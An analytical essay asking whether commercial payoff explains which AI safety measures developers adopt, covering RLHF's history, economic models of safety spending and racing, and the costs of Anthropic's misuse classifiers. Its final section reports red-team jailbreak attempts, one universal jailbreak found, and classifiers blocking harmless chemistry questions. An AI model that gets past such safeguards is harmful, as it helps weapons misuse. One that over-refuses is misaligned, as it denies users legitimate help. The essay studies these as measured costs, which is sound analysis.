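# Costly AI safety measures without product payoff, and whether commerce explains what developers adopt

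## The commercial account of adoption and what would count against it

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. Developers mostly decide for themselves which ones to use. Some, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, have become routine across the industry, while others exist mainly in research papers. One common explanation for the difference is that developers adopt the techniques that improve their products and neglect the rest.

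The commercial account holds that usefulness to a product is the main reason a developer adopts a safety technique. Adoption means regular use of the technique in training, testing or running a company's models, so publishing a paper about a technique does not count as adopting it. The companies are mostly frontier developers, which train the largest and most capable general-purpose models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies them as companies that train models needing tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation. The standard examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

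Much of what these developers do for safety has no obvious place in a product. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties specified levels of model capability to required safeguards. It might commit the company to protect a model better against theft once tests show that the model could help somebody build a biological weapon. A misuse classifier is an automated system that reads users' requests or the model's answers and blocks any it rates as dangerous. It takes computing power to run and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Neither a framework nor a classifier improves the answers customers get to ordinary questions.

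A company may still gain from a safety measure, either directly or indirectly. A direct payoff is revenue gained or cost saved because the measure makes the product better for its buyers. For example, a bank has good reason to pay more for a model that does not leak account details. An indirect payoff comes from another source, such as reputation, recruitment, lower liability or lighter regulation. Delaney and colleagues sort companies' motives for safety research into usefulness, which corresponds to a direct payoff, and reputation and regulation, which correspond to indirect ones. Companies have to weigh any payoff against what people in the field call the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a safety measure imposes.

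### Who holds the account

The economic argument is that investors expect a return, and alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) earns one only where it makes a model better at its tasks, so money goes to capabilities work instead. *Who aligns the alignment researchers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the argument about this bluntly.

Critics of the companies have built on this reasoning. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* grants that most people at OpenAI probably have sincere motives, but distinguishes an organisation's aims from those of its staff and argues that revenue will always be at least one aim behind a company's technical decisions. It contends that alignment work often turns into "product development in disguise", and finds it suspicious that the leading research directions suit product development so well.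 *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists some signs of the same pressure: research teams have moved closer to product teams, companies keep more findings to themselves, and alignment research has overlooked side effects such as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user.

Some people who want more alignment research also accept the commercial account. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, argues in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that the major laboratories train on feedback because competition requires it, whether or not they care deeply about alignment. It concludes that developers will want safety techniques that have a "negative tax", meaning that they improve the model as they make it safer. AE Studio gives ten research papers as examples, and concedes that not every technique will have this benefit. It has a stake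 in the answer, because it is asking for government money to fund more such research. The ten papers report experiments showing that some safety techniques raise performance, but they don't show that developers choose techniques for that reason.

Delaney and colleagues come closer to testing the commercial account. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Of these, 39 per cent were about better ways of using human feedback, the area closest to a product. They found no papers on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, and expected the companies to gain little new incentive to write any. These findings fit the commercial account. But 24 per cent of the papers were about interpretability, research into what a model's internal computations represent, whose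 use to a paying customer is much less clear.

Delaney and colleagues note that a company loses an advantage over competitors when it publishes safety work that also improves its models. Commercially useful work therefore probably makes up a larger share of the companies' safety research than of their published papers, and correcting the count for this would favour the commercial account. Readers also cannot tell from the papers which techniques the companies use.

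### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The account's best case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text and has usually had further training on sample instructions and answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The developer then adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Raters are necessary because nobody can write down a formal measure of a good reply, as Chalkidis (2025) explains in *Decoding Alignment*.

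RLHF began as alignment research. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful system was to have people evaluate its actions by their expected consequences and train it towards the actions they rated well. The harder problem was what to do when the consequences became too difficult for people to judge, and he hoped AI assistants could then help. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problem. He therefore saw RLHF as the basic version that had to work first.

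RLHF then became a product technique. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up paper made the method what Christiano calls production-ready, and other OpenAI staff began applying it to the company's products. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In 2025, after surveying six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, Chalkidis called RLHF and related methods the de facto cornerstone of this stage of training. He relied on the companies' own documents, so his survey covers only what they report doing.

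Christiano believes companies would have adopted RLHF without the alignment researchers. He wrote his essay partly to answer the charge that his work had sped up AI by making it more profitable. He argues that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because a developer could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good answers. He also argues that as the commercial stakes grew, it became increasingly certain that somebody would do RLHF anyway.

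A critic who replied below the essay found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the OpenAI model it descended from, and therefore deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. The critic added that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the years between the two. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved a good deal in the meantime, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He named John Schulman's team at OpenAI as one that would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, on its own. The critic did not find this example convincing because Schulman also had safety motives.

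A few weeks later, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved badly in public and seemed to offer a natural experiment. The critic took it as an example of a commercial product without RLHF, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Another participant blamed poor training data, noting that earlier models without RLHF had not shown the same faults, and the disagreement was not resolved.

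Either answer is a problem for the commercial account. If Christiano is right, OpenAI funded several years of work that had only modest commercial value at the time. If the critic is right, a large return was available, but no company pursued it until people with other motives had built the method. Payoff explains the spread of RLHF much better than its origin. This doesn't refute the account, which is defined as being about adoption, but predicting which techniques will be available to adopt requires something more.

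Another weakness of RLHF as evidence is that it makes models both safer in some respects and easier to sell. A developer that cared only about safety would use it, and so would one that cared only about profit, so its success fits both the commercial account and the opposite view. The informative measures are those that cost money, slow developers down or lose them customers, without improving the product.

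### Three versions of the claim

The claim that commerce explains adoption can mean any of three things, and an observation that refutes one may still be consistent with another.

The strict version is that developers adopt only measures with a direct payoff. *Who aligns the alignment researchers* amounts to this version if read as a rule without exceptions. The strict version is easy to test because, unlike the others, it would be refuted by one good counterexample: a measure in regular use that costs the company something and does not make the product better for its buyers. A misuse classifier that slows answers and blocks harmless questions from chemists would qualify, provided that customers were not choosing the product because of the classifier.

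On the broad version of the account, every measure that developers adopt has a direct or indirect payoff. This claim is hard to refute, because somebody would have to show that an adopted measure brings the company no benefit by any route, and the list of possible routes has no end. A costly classifier may reassure regulators, a decision to withhold a model may bring publicity, and a measure for the welfare of AI models may please employees. Each of these suggestions may well be true, but if a defender can always propose one more benefit, the claim no longer rules out anything a developer might do.

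A second fault is that a measure's payoff, even if real, does not show that the company adopted the measure because of it. A shopkeeper who returns a lost wallet may gain a loyal customer, but may have returned it for some other reason. The commercial account is a claim about companies' reasons, so a list of benefits does not establish it.

The broad version of the commercial account is close to a definition, but it becomes testable if its defenders accept two conditions. They should say how the company would benefit, and roughly how much, before they look at what it did. They should also expect other companies that stand to gain the same benefit to act the same way. For example, if someone claims that a developer runs an expensive safeguard for its reputation, it counts against the claim if a cheaper measure would have earned as good a reputation, or if the safeguard cost far more than any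 plausible gain in customers or goodwill.

Pressure from employees is a hard case for the commercial account. A company that funds safety work because its best researchers would otherwise leave is protecting its ability to compete, and recruitment is an indirect payoff under the definition above. Yet the payoff exists only because the researchers care about safety for reasons of their own. A defender of the commercial account can fairly call the company's response commercial, but cannot also claim that motives other than profit have no influence, since those motives create the pressure. If a company's leaders fund a measure that no employee, customer or official has asked for, the measure has no payoff of this kind. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the values of staff and leaders may produce more safety research than the incentives would. They leave values out of their analysis, partly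 because it is unclear how those values affect the choice between kinds of research and partly because rising stakes may make companies more driven by profit.

The mixed version holds that commerce is the main driver of adoption but not the only one. It matches the definition of the commercial account most closely, and most people would probably defend it if pressed. No single case refutes it, because it is a claim about proportions. It would count against this version if, across cases, developers adopted and kept measures without a foreseeable payoff about as readily as measures with one, or if companies in the same market behaved so differently that their market explained little. The mixed version would also be wrong if every apparent exception turned out to have a commercial payoff, since commerce would then be the only driver.

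Finding such a pattern requires looking at the measures developers neglected as well as those they adopted, and the reasons for neglect vary. One answer in Buck Shlegeris's *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021), a public question session with the staff of an alignment laboratory, gives a simple model in which laboratories build aligned AI if the pressure on them to use reliable techniques exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure can come from leaders and employees. Inconvenience includes much besides money. A technique may need unfamiliar software, more components, or a kind of work the organisation is bad at, such as managing human raters. It may also need an independent team of testers whose objections are taken seriously.

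On that model, a laboratory may fail to use a good technique because it did not care, because it cared somewhat but found the technique too awkward, or because the technique was not competitive at all. Only the last reason is clearly commercial, though there is no sharp line between awkwardness and cost. We therefore cannot automatically count a neglected measure as evidence for the commercial account or an adopted one as evidence against it.

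Chance is another rival to the commercial explanation. A reply to the LessWrong post *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that before a research direction has produced strong results, a laboratory's decision to invest in it depends heavily on what happens to appeal to its research leaders and whether a good researcher happens to be free and keen. The commenter is discussing interpretability, and thinks hopes of better capabilities explain only a small part of its popularity. If that is right, laboratories adopted some costly measures by chance, rather than for profit or on principle.

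### Four questions to ask of a costly measure

This kind of argument can establish what each version implies, but neither it nor economists' formal models of the same incentives can show which version is true. To find out, we need to examine the record of particular measures, and four questions clarify how that record bears on the commercial account.

1. Was the cost large for the company?
2. Was a payoff foreseeable when the company made its decision?
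3. Did the company keep the measure when its cost rose?
4. Would a rival interested only in profit have done the same?

Cost is the first thing to consider, because adopting a cheap measure is weak evidence about why companies adopt safeguards. A company may adopt one on a faint hope of good publicity, or out of habit. Cost also depends on the company's circumstances. A bill that would strain a new company is negligible for one with billions in revenue, and a two-week delay matters more when a competitor is about to launch.

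Whether a company adopted a safety measure for commercial reasons depends on what it expected when it made the decision. A benefit that nobody expected cannot have motivated the decision, even if it makes the decision look commercial in hindsight. A company that expected a payoff and never received it still acted for commercial reasons. The best evidence is a document from the time of the decision, and the weakest is an explanation that the company gives afterwards.

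Announcing a safety measure while it costs little is weak evidence of a company's motives. Better evidence is whether the company keeps the measure when demand for computing power grows or a competitor pulls ahead. If it then drops the measure or lets a promise lapse, commerce becomes the likelier explanation of its conduct. Critics usually cite the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team as an example. However, companies also drop measures because something better has replaced them, and keep measures because a law obliges them to, so these explanations need to be checked too.

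The question about a rival interested only in profit is the hardest to answer, because such a company may not exist. The nearest substitute is to compare real competitors. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that without regulation safety research is optional, so cautious laboratories apply it and slow down while reckless ones ignore it and move ahead. The essay offers no data, but if its premises hold, a costly measure that only some developers adopt is a sign that those developers have motives beyond profit. Competition will also tend to put their less scrupulous rivals in the lead, which would make the commercial account more accurate over time, even if it were false of several companies today.

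The strict version fails if a developer regularly uses a costly measure that brings no direct payoff. Under the two conditions given above, a case counts against the broad version only if all four of these are true: the cost was large, no payoff of comparable size was foreseeable, the company kept the measure as the cost grew, and a rival that wanted only money would not have adopted it.

RLHF is a case where commerce explains adoption fairly well. Its development took years of staff time and new infrastructure for working with language models. Christiano recalls that his schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5, but he doesn't say how much money the work took. Using RLHF requires a steady supply of human ratings, and it can weaken abilities the model already had. AE Studio cites 2023 work by Lin and colleagues that tried to recover those abilities by averaging the model's parameters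 from before and after the training. RLHF was therefore costly, though the cost is hard to express as a share of OpenAI's spending at the time.

When Christiano's project began in 2017, few people outside it expected the method to be practical, let alone profitable. By the time OpenAI put it into products, the benefits were clear. The models followed instructions better, which is a direct payoff, and insulted users less often, which Delaney and colleagues class as a gain in reputation. Adopting the method therefore had a foreseeable payoff, even though starting the research may not have had one.

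The cost of human ratings rose as models grew, and Delaney and colleagues warn that collecting enough of them for advanced systems might become too expensive. Developers kept the method but turned increasingly to ratings and sample answers that other AI models produce, a shift that Chalkidis traces in the companies' documents. One would expect a firm that wants a good product to keep the benefit while cutting the cost, although a firm that wanted only safety might have done the same.

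A rival that cared only for profit would very probably have used RLHF, since all five companies in Chalkidis's survey use it or something close to it, even though they differ a good deal in how they talk about safety. It is unclear from the record whether such a rival would have invented it. In the dispute over Christiano's essay, every team that either side named included people who had come to the work at least partly out of concern for safety, and nobody could point to an early RLHF project that had started without such people.

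## Economic models of why a firm pays for safety

Economists explain a company's spending on safety in much the same way as its other spending: it buys a measure when it expects to get back more than it pays. For an AI developer the returns can come from four places, so a company that wants only profit adopts a measure if

*C* < *R* + *L* + *G* + *S*

*C* is the cost of the measure, including computing power, staff time and any delay to a launch. It also includes what the company could have earned by using the same people and chips for other work. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a profit-seeking company stops paying for safety once another use of the money returns more.

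*R* is the added revenue from a better product, the only direct payoff in the rule. It is negative if the measure drives customers away. *L* is the expected loss that the company itself avoids, which is the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost the company in damages, fines and lost reputation. *G* is the expected cost of regulation avoided, which is the cost of stricter rules multiplied by how much less likely the measure makes them. *S* is what the company saves on pay and hiring because staff who care about safety stay.

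A hypothetical company has assets of $20 billion and three measures it could run for a year. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Cost (*C*) | Revenue (*R*) | Losses avoided (*L*) | Regulation avoided (*G*) | Staff retained (*S*) | Total return | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak training | 10 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 28 | Yes |
| Fraud filter | 20 | −4 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 23 | Yes |
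| Catastrophe safeguard | 60 | −5 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 35 | No |

Leak training teaches the model not to reveal confidential information. Business customers will pay extra for that, so the direct payoff alone justifies the measure. The fraud filter blocks requests for help with scams and loses the firm a few honest customers. But it cuts the yearly chance of a $400 million scandal from 5 to 2 per cent, which is worth an expected $12 million a year. Only this indirect payoff justifies the filter.

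The catastrophe safeguard costs $60 million and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. That reduction is worth $1 billion a year to society. But the company cannot lose more than its $20 billion, so it values the reduction at only $20 million a year and does not adopt the safeguard.

### What customers will pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each business. Each business then decides how much safety training to add and how much to sell. The businesses bear the whole cost of accidents, but the developer still has a reason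 to prevent them because it can charge more for a safer model.

Bargaining weakens that reason because the developer keeps only part of the gain its safety training creates. It may therefore do less safety training than would maximise the combined profits of everyone in the market. The businesses generally do more than that amount because they compete with one another. If Tsoy is right, a developer may neglect even measures that improve the product, so a useful technique that nobody has adopted is not in itself evidence against the commercial account.

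Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The result therefore applies to measures like leak training, but has little bearing on the catastrophe safeguard.

Customers must also be able to tell which products are safer. Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, doubt that they can. Buyers cannot inspect a complex machine-learning model, and even its developer may misjudge how it will fail. Many of the people harmed are not buyers. When a court system uses a biased program to assess defendants before trial, the defendants suffer and the buyer may not notice. In such cases both *R* and *L* are small, even when the harm is great.

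### Racing against rivals

Competition increases what a firm loses by adopting any safety measure that takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

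Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, which gives

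*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Knowledge makes matters worse. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent, because a team with a narrow lead cuts safety to protect it.

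In this model, a team's motives are represented by its enmity, *e*. A company that cares only about its own profit has an *e* of 1, because it gains nothing when a rival succeeds, so losing the race is as bad for it as causing a disaster. A company that would be fairly content to see somebody else build a safe system has a lower *e*. Motives can matter a great deal even in a fierce race. For example, with two ignorant teams and μ at 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of disaster from 50 per cent to zero.

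In other models, the race unfolds over time. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. Against a safe rival, unsafe development earns 2.4 per round and safe development earns 1.0. Against an unsafe rival, they earn 2.0 and 0.6. Unsafe development is therefore better in every round, and its only drawback is a risk to the company itself that builds up and takes effect later. A profit-seeking player develops safely only if the expected loss from that risk outweighs the extra income and the lead.

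Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for a race between three developers, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers take 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1 per cent.

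Gan attributes the difference to two causes: each developer bears only part of the danger it adds, and each wants the prize for arriving early. Removing the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk, but the share depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 per cent. If a single developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its sacrifice achieves much less than a common rule would.

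The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that the model's developers race at the assumed speed. The model also leaves customers out of the developers' final payoff. It shows how a race could put cautious developers at a disadvantage, but it does not estimate the size of that disadvantage for any real company.

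Even in a race, a company that wants only profit may pay for safety if it expects others to do the same. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would prefer that everyone took care but each is tempted not to. Let *p* be the probability that a rival takes care. Taking care is then the better choice if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

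where *a* is the company's payoff if both take care, *b* if it takes care alone, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. A costly measure can therefore be a commercial bid for cooperation, especially early in a long contest, when companies can still establish trust. One would expect a company making such a bid to publicise the measure and to drop it if rivals did not follow. A measure that a developer keeps for years without any response from rivals is harder to explain in this way.

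The models disagree about whether companies should know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance of capabilities is safest, whereas Askell and colleagues recommend openness because it builds trust. Gan reports a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The disagreement probably arises because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, without agreements, while companies that interact repeatedly can reward restraint if they can see it.

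### Regulation avoided and staff retained

A company may also spend on safety to discourage legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model consumers who must pay to campaign for regulation. Consumers will campaign only if a law would improve on what they already have by more than the campaign costs, so companies can prevent the campaign by restraining themselves first. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth $100 million to consumers and a campaign would cost them $30 million. Voluntary measures worth slightly more than $70 million to consumers would then prevent the campaign.

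Maxwell and colleagues also find that a greater threat of regulation led firms to cut their releases of toxic chemicals. Their proxy for the threat is membership of conservation groups. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict laws, especially when every company in the industry took part.

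If this is why AI developers pay for safety, their measures should be visible to outsiders, no stronger than necessary, and preferably shared by the whole industry. A measure that nobody outside the company can observe adds nothing to *G*. The theory also doesn't easily explain why a developer would go well beyond its competitors at its own expense, unless officials had made clear that they wanted that much.

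A similar theory supports the staff term. In a model by the economists de Bettignies and Robinson, some employees value the chance to correct social problems through their work, and the company captures part of that value, presumably through lower pay or easier recruitment. This can give the company a reason to lobby for bad rules, which leave more problems for it to correct voluntarily. On this theory, a developer that funds safety work while opposing safety laws may be following a consistent commercial strategy.

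### Harms larger than the company

The catastrophe safeguard failed mainly because the company's assets limited what it could lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused. Someone with $30,000 will treat the risk of a $100,000 liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one, because they would lose everything either way. Shavell's commercial example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that could cause billions of dollars in losses by running a nuclear plant. The company may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

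In the model, *x* is the cost of taking care and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases. The harm is *h* and the company's assets are *y*. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

A company that is neutral towards risk, and liable for every accident it causes, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

When the company's assets are smaller than the harm, it takes too little care, and if they are small enough, it takes none. The size of the disaster then no longer affects its decision. The invented company would value its catastrophe safeguard at the same $20 million whether the disaster cost $20 billion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

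In Shavell's model, firms with more assets take more care. A developer with a very rich parent company therefore has more commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe than a smaller independent one, if courts could make the parent pay.

Insurance alone does not solve the problem, because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have to bear. A government can make insurance compulsory, but this increases care only if insurers can see how careful a company is and adjust their terms accordingly. Otherwise, an insured company may take less care. Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this may exclude some that should be allowed to operate.

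A company's incentive to take care depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company can avoid liability entirely by taking due care. Shavell shows that this can lead a company to take the socially best level of care even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the possible harm. A profit-seeking developer might therefore spend heavily to prevent a disaster it could not fully pay for, but only up to the level of care a court would require.

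Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote that AI companies might give too little weight to catastrophes for Shavell's reason. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, extends the point to frontier developers, arguing that market forces reinforce liability for ordinary product accidents but give companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. A company's incentives can weaken further if it expects a government rescue or its founders are overconfident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours a form of compulsory insurance, but the basic argument about assets does not depend on that proposal.

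The best place to look for a counterexample to the commercial account is therefore spending to guard against harms far greater than the developer could ever pay for. Such spending brings in little or no revenue if the likely victims are not customers, and the losses it saves the company cannot exceed the company's assets. Any further commercial reason for it would have to come from regulation or staff. A defender of the account could still reply that the same safeguard prevents smaller accidents, such as a failed attack that embarrasses the company. The counterexample would be strongest if the safeguard did little to prevent smaller accidents and cost much more than due care required.

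A company's leaders might also pay for a safeguard because they expect to be among the victims of a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team scores zero after a disaster, and in Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys every developer's stake. This motive would be self-interested but would have little to do with selling a product.

### The assumed motive

These models cannot establish why a real developer pays for safety, because each of them assumes a motive. Tsoy's companies maximise profit, and Shavell's injurers look after their own wealth. Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven only by profit to study a "worst case scenario", but say they do not find this assumption plausible. They argue that companies consist of people who care about the effects of their products, and that such motives rarely push against responsible development. They were employees of a developer,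 which gave them some interest in holding this view. They also warn that treating companies as driven by profit can be self-fulfilling.

The terms of the decision rule are also easy to adjust. The catastrophe safeguard falls $25 million short, but it would pass if retaining the company's safety researchers were worth $34 million instead of $8 million. An outsider could not easily disprove either figure. The estimates therefore have to come from evidence independent of the decision, such as rates of pay and resignation for *S*, past lawsuits for *L*, and the cost of complying with similar laws for *G*.

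## Running costs of misuse classifiers, as measured by their makers

A misuse classifier that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is the closest real equivalent of the hypothetical catastrophe safeguard. Most of the people it protects are not customers, and the harm it guards against is larger than any developer could pay for. Developers can estimate its running cost. Anthropic has published detailed figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. Its staff produced the cost and refusal figures, largely from traffic that outsiders cannot see.

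### From written rules to a blocked answer

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get round this training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model answer anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a second safeguard, in which separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs.

The process starts with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language. It lists forbidden subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. To change what the system blocks, Anthropic edits the rules and generates new training examples.

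A language model without the usual safety training then writes requests and answers covering both parts of the list. A second model removes any accidental refusals by the first. The researchers vary the examples by translating and rewording them and by including known kinds of jailbreak. They also mix in harmless requests from contractors.

They use this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier assesses the user's request. After each token (a word or part of a word) the main model produces, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore see an answer as the model writes it.

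Lowering a classifier's threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. Their design requirements included low running costs, quick answers and few false positives, as well as resistance to attack.

### The first system

The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding, and refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited outsiders to try to break it, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all forbidden questions. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, conceded that so many refusals and such high computing costs might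 make the system impractical to deploy.

The researchers built the improved version's classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and expanded the list of permitted subjects. This version refused more than 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the main model alone, but it needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, one entrant found a universal jailbreak.

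The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase was about 19 refusals, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The figure also covers only rules about chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules on weapons, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74 per cent. Chemists could expect a higher rate, since the classifiers blocked 3.4 per cent of users' chemistry questions, in addition to those the model itself refused, and 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level test.

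The 23.7 per cent overhead is estimated from the prices Anthropic charges customers, which may not match its own costs. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges and found an average of 19,323 tokens going in and 607 coming out, so about 97 per cent of the text the classifiers had to process was input. Most of the overhead came from putting every request through a second, smaller model, so the percentage depends heavily on how expensive the main model is.

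### Using the model's own activations

The next step was to avoid processing every request twice. As a language model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe scores harmfulness by taking a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights learned from labelled examples. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is calculating the sum.

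In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes cost almost nothing to run and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent the size of the main model. They withheld the true costs "for commercial reasons" and gave illustrative ones. They had not tested the probes against people specifically trying to defeat them.

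*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's openly available Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much computation a probe can save. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The researchers built the new system in stages. They first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the request that led to it. The exchange classifier made the system harder to break but needed 50 per cent more computing power. They then put a classifier that used less computing power in front of it, which passed on only about 10 per cent of traffic. Together with newer models and other efficiency gains, this cut the computing power needed by a factor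 of 5.4. Finally, they replaced the first of the two classifiers with a probe.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. A harmless request that the probe flags therefore usually gets a second check instead of a refusal.

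Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation required. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests to be refused. Outside testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that draws detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

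### Which figures can be compared

The overheads of 23.7 per cent and 1 per cent are not directly comparable, because the first is for guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and measured it alongside its successors, which allows a fairer comparison than setting these overheads, or the figures of 0.38 and 0.05, side by side.

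| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Share of production requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Finished system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The finished system uses about one twenty-ninth as much computation as the older design and about one fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

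Measured against the rebuilt older design, refusals fell by about a third, much less than the 87 per cent drop that Anthropic advertises, which compares 0.38 with 0.05. The finished system refused slightly more than either of the two before it. The 0.38 figure also counts extra refusals across whole conversations, while 0.05 counts every flagged request, including any that the system was right to flag. The trial was a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores live traffic without affecting users.

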